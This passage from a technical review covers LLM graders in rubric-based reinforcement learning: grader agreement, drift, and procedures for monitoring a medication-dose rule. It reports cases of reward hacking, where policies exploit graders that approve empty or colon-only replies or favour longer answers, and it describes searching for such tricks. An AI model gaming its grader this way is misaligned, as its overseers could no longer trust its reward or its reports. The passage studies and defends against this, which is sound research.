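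Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, provide more direct evidence by changing the reward and keeping the grader the same. With a standard rubric reward, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy to the original model on only 3.1% of medical prompts, and the replies were nearly four times as long. The researchers then added a measure of precision, $P$, which is the share of sentences that are both factually correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. They combined it with the weighted share of criteria met, $C$:

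$$R = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

This reward is high only if both parts are high, so adding unnecessary sentences to a reply lowers the reward. The preference rate rose to 68.0%, while the share of criteria met fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%.

Vague criteria can hurt training about as much as missing ones. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained on the original medical rubrics scored 52.0 on a HealthBench subset. The score was 43.2 when the researchers deleted half of the criteria and 43.7 when they added vague ones.

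### How well does a fixed test predict training results?

Zhou, Li and colleagues also compared five graders on 940 criteria labelled by experts, then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each grader. Before training, the model scored 23.4 on the HealthBench subset.

| Grader | Kappa with experts | Trained policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 48.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 |
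| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.80 | 56.6 |

The grader with the lowest kappa trained the worst policy, so the fixed test had some predictive value. But the two graders with a kappa of 0.74 produced policies 7.7 points apart, while raising kappa from 0.76 to 0.80 made almost no difference. With 940 criteria, the margin of error on each kappa is about 0.04, so this test can barely separate the best four graders. Kappa also doesn't distinguish wrong passes from wrong fails, which can affect training differently.

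Qwen3-30B-A3B did much worse in the test by Mahmoud and colleagues, where it agreed with the panel on only 61.9% of medical criteria, mostly because it passed criteria it should have failed. The two teams may have used different versions of the model. This study also gave the model one criterion per call, while the other gave it the whole rubric at once. A test result therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, so developers should test the exact combination they will use in training.

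Other studies also find that a grader's accuracy is only loosely related to how much the trained policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite VerifyBench, where graders that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They also describe a maths grader that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. The 81% figure doesn't apply to rubrics, since GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and a smaller share of science criteria, yet the policies trained with it still improved for a while by the panel's standards.

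Graders of similar accuracy can also produce policies with different habits, which an agreement rate would not show. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter grader trained policies about as well as a 235-billion-parameter grader and a Claude Sonnet model. But the Claude Sonnet grader gave higher rewards to longer replies, and more of the resulting policy's replies hit the length limit.

### Do error rates change as the policy improves?

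A better policy may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested this with 15 models in *Variation in Verification* (2025). Each model answered questions in maths, general knowledge and logic, and graded the models' answers without seeing the correct ones. When the answering model was stronger, graders rejected a much smaller share of its wrong answers but accepted only a slightly larger share of its correct ones.

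Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers one grader rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. If its false-negative rate had been 5% throughout, J would have fallen from 0.63 to 0.12. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found no consistent link between a question's difficulty and how often graders rejected wrong answers to it, so the tendency of stronger models to fail on harder questions may not explain the change.

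This experiment compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training. A policy in training could drift less, because it starts from the same model, or more, because training reinforces outputs that fool the grader. The steady results with GPT-OSS-120B in the medical and science runs suggest that a good grader doesn't necessarily deteriorate.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes another grader that stayed reliable as a reward source. Its reward is the estimated probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated this probability once on answers by four other models, then left the calibration unchanged. They checked it against an answer key on 25,600 of the policy's samples per run. The probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for a more standard reward from the same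 model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Questions with an answer key are a favourable case, though, and the result may not extend to rubrics.

Rerunning the grader on old replies can't detect this kind of drift. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring drift as one minus the correlation between a grader's current and original scores on a fixed set of replies. This would show whether an update to the grader had changed its verdicts. But if the grader stays the same, its scores on those replies will differ only by random variation, even if the policy has learned a new way to get high scores it doesn't deserve.

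A second grader can help check whether a gain in reward is real if it reads new replies. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a policy with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, and the policy's average score on 81 test prompts rose by 0.039. When GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh replies to the same prompts, the gain was only 0.023. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 with Gemini as the grader, but only from 25 to 26 with GPT-5.4-mini. Part of the difference may come from using new replies, so the gap is worth investigating but doesn't prove that the policy had exploited Gemini.

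### Choosing and protecting a grader

Developers have used LLM graders in training since before detailed rubrics became common. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) used a language model to grade replies against safety rules. Teams can now choose from many more models, and some test several before training.

Ryu and colleagues tested five candidate graders on 40 replies from the untrained policy. They compared each grader's output with the majority judgment of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on all five kinds of judgment their experiments required. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the highest average correlation, at 0.714, although a larger Qwen model did slightly better on rubric criteria (0.735 against 0.719).

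Testing every judgment the reward needs is a good idea, and it showed that all five candidate graders were poor at deciding whether a sentence was necessary, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.58. The researchers therefore replaced that question with a calculation based on which criteria each sentence helped to meet. But 40 replies are too few to tell similar graders apart, and a correlation doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict.

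Developers can also look for tricks that fool the grader before the policy finds them. Gupta and Joshi describe LLM graders that approved a reply consisting only of a colon, and others that approved empty replies. In one study, training the grader to reject such tricks reduced wrong passes during reinforcement learning from an average of 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that the tricks had caused. A new search still found tricks that worked on the improved graders 9–31% of the time. Developers therefore need to repeat the search and training, and a grader that passes such a test may still be open to other tricks.

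### Using repeatability in the reward

*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated grading to decide which criteria should count towards the reward. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 replies, and the grader checks every criterion five times on each reply. If the verdicts on a criterion vary as much between repeated checks of one reply as between different replies, the apparent differences between replies are mostly noise.

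Let $\phi$ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same reply. With $K$ runs per reply, the share of the variation in average verdicts that comes from real differences between replies is

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1+(K-1)\phi}$$

The method normally drops a criterion for that prompt unless there is at least a 55% probability that $\rho_K$ is one half or more. With five runs, $\rho_K$ is at least one half only if $\phi$ is at least 1/6. It keeps criteria when there is too little evidence, and always keeps those with a weight of 8 or more.

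On HealthBench, a small Qwen3 policy scored 49.7 with this method and 46.2 with a reward that averaged the same five verdicts but kept every criterion. Dropping the same share of criteria at random lowered the score to 43.1, so the choice of criteria mattered. The model that graded the training replies also graded this test, which could have favoured this method. But experts comparing the two policies' replies blind preferred this method's in 72 of 100 pairs and the other's in 9.

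The gain depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 55% to 40% gave a score of 46.7, and raising it to 70% gave 44.6, which is below the score with no filter.

The method can also remove a useful signal. Suppose half of the 16 replies are compliant and pass the dose rule in 95% of runs, while the rest are like the two-tablet reply and pass in 70%. Then $\phi$ is 0.11 and $\rho_5$ is 0.38, so the method would probably drop the dose rule for this prompt. Averaging the five verdicts would keep the 0.25 gap in pass rates, which trains the policy to state the figure. A developer could avoid this loss by protecting the criterion, which has a weight of only 5 in the running example.

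The filter doesn't check whether verdicts are correct either, so it can keep a criterion that the grader misreads the same way in every run.

Yin and colleagues report that agreement with experts rose from 72% to 96% for their main grader on a set of finance and law questions. This comparison probably overstates the benefit. The method dropped about 15% of items, which could have removed at most 15 of the original 28 percentage points of error. The rest of the improvement must come from differences in the verdicts or in the expert labels, which included a third option, "drop", only for the new method.

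In the same study, greedy decoding made verdicts more stable but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with high reasoning effort. This supports the earlier warning against choosing a grader for repeatability alone, although the difference in reasoning effort may explain part of the drop.

### A procedure for the dose rule

The following procedure applies these findings to the dose rule. Most of its thresholds are judgements that a developer should adjust to how serious a wrong pass would be.

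Before training, the developer settles the rule's wording, for example by adding "in milligrams; a number of tablets does not count", and fixes the grader's model version, prompt and settings. Two people then label replies from the untrained policy. The held-out set should contain about 200 ordinary rule-breaking replies and a similar number of compliant ones, plus a separate group of near misses, perhaps 20 for each of the three types of wrong pass.

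The limit should apply to the upper end of the 95% interval for the false-positive rate, so that a grader can't pass a small test by luck. With a 10% limit, the number of wrong passes allowed depends on the size of the test.

| Rule-breaking replies | Wrong passes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 13% |
| 100 | 4 | 44% |
| 200 | 11 | 70% |
| 400 | 28 | 97% |

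If a developer sets a strict limit on the false-positive rate, a small test will usually reject even a good grader, so the developer needs more labels. The false-negative rate also needs a limit, because otherwise a grader that fails every response would qualify.

The developer should run the grader five times on every reply, with the settings used in training. The developer can use one run per reply for the interval above and the others to find rule-breaking replies that pass every time, which are the easiest for a policy to exploit. The developer also tests three paraphrases of the rule and a version that only adds a blank line. The grader should fail an empty reply, a single colon, and a reply that claims to have stated the maximum dose but hasn't.

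If two graders pass the fixed test, it is worth doing a short training run with each, because graders with the same kappa can produce very different policies. Human raters should label the resulting replies, since each grader's reward would favour the policy trained on it.

**During training.** Every 50 steps, people label a random sample of new replies without seeing the verdicts. For example, they might label 100 replies that the grader passed and 50 that it failed. Suppose the grader passes 80% of all replies at step 200, and the labels show that 12 of the 100 passes and 2 of the 50 fails are wrong. Wrong passes then make up 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% of all replies, and correct fails make up 0.20 × 0.96 = 19.2%. The false-positive rate is

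$$\frac{9.6}{9.6+19.2} = 33\%$$

The grader is passing a third of the rule-breaking replies, even though only 12% of its passes are wrong. Given the uncertainty in the 12%, the share of rule-breaking replies it passes is probably between 23% and 45%, well above the limit.

People should also compare some of the policy's replies with the original model's, without using the rule. If they increasingly prefer the original model's replies, the rule is probably incomplete, and a different grader won't fix that.

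Training should pause if the lower end of the interval for the false-positive rate rises above 10%, or if the grader's reward has risen over three checks while the share of compliant replies, estimated from the labels, has not. The developer then returns to the checkpoint with the highest labelled compliance and corrects the rule or the grader. Before training resumes, the grader must pass a new held-out test that includes recent replies.

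| Threshold | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the false-positive interval | 10% | Judgement; a developer worried about overdoses might choose 5% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | Judgement; wrong fails usually do less harm |
| Passes on any one type of near miss | Half | Partly evidence: in one experiment, the policy didn't exploit a wrong pass that occurred half the time |
| Extra reversals from a paraphrase, compared with the blank line | 2 percentage points | Judgement |
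| Steps between checks | 50 | Partly evidence: policies began exploiting deliberate grader biases after 68 to 478 steps |
| Labels per check | 150 | Judgement, based mainly on cost |
| Checks without improvement before a pause | 3 | Judgement |

The figure of 68 to 478 steps comes from a study that Gupta and Joshi describe. Two of the eight biases in that study were never exploited. A run with larger training steps could need more frequent checks.

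Developers who can't collect this many labels can use a warning sign that Mahmoud and colleagues developed. They generate replies from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how probable the policy finds those replies with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the policy has learned to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the weak grader's reward kept rising. The measure needs no labels or second grader, so developers can calculate it often and ask people to label replies when it stops improving. But it only tracks how well the policy has learned the rubric, so developers can't use it to detect that the rubric is incomplete.
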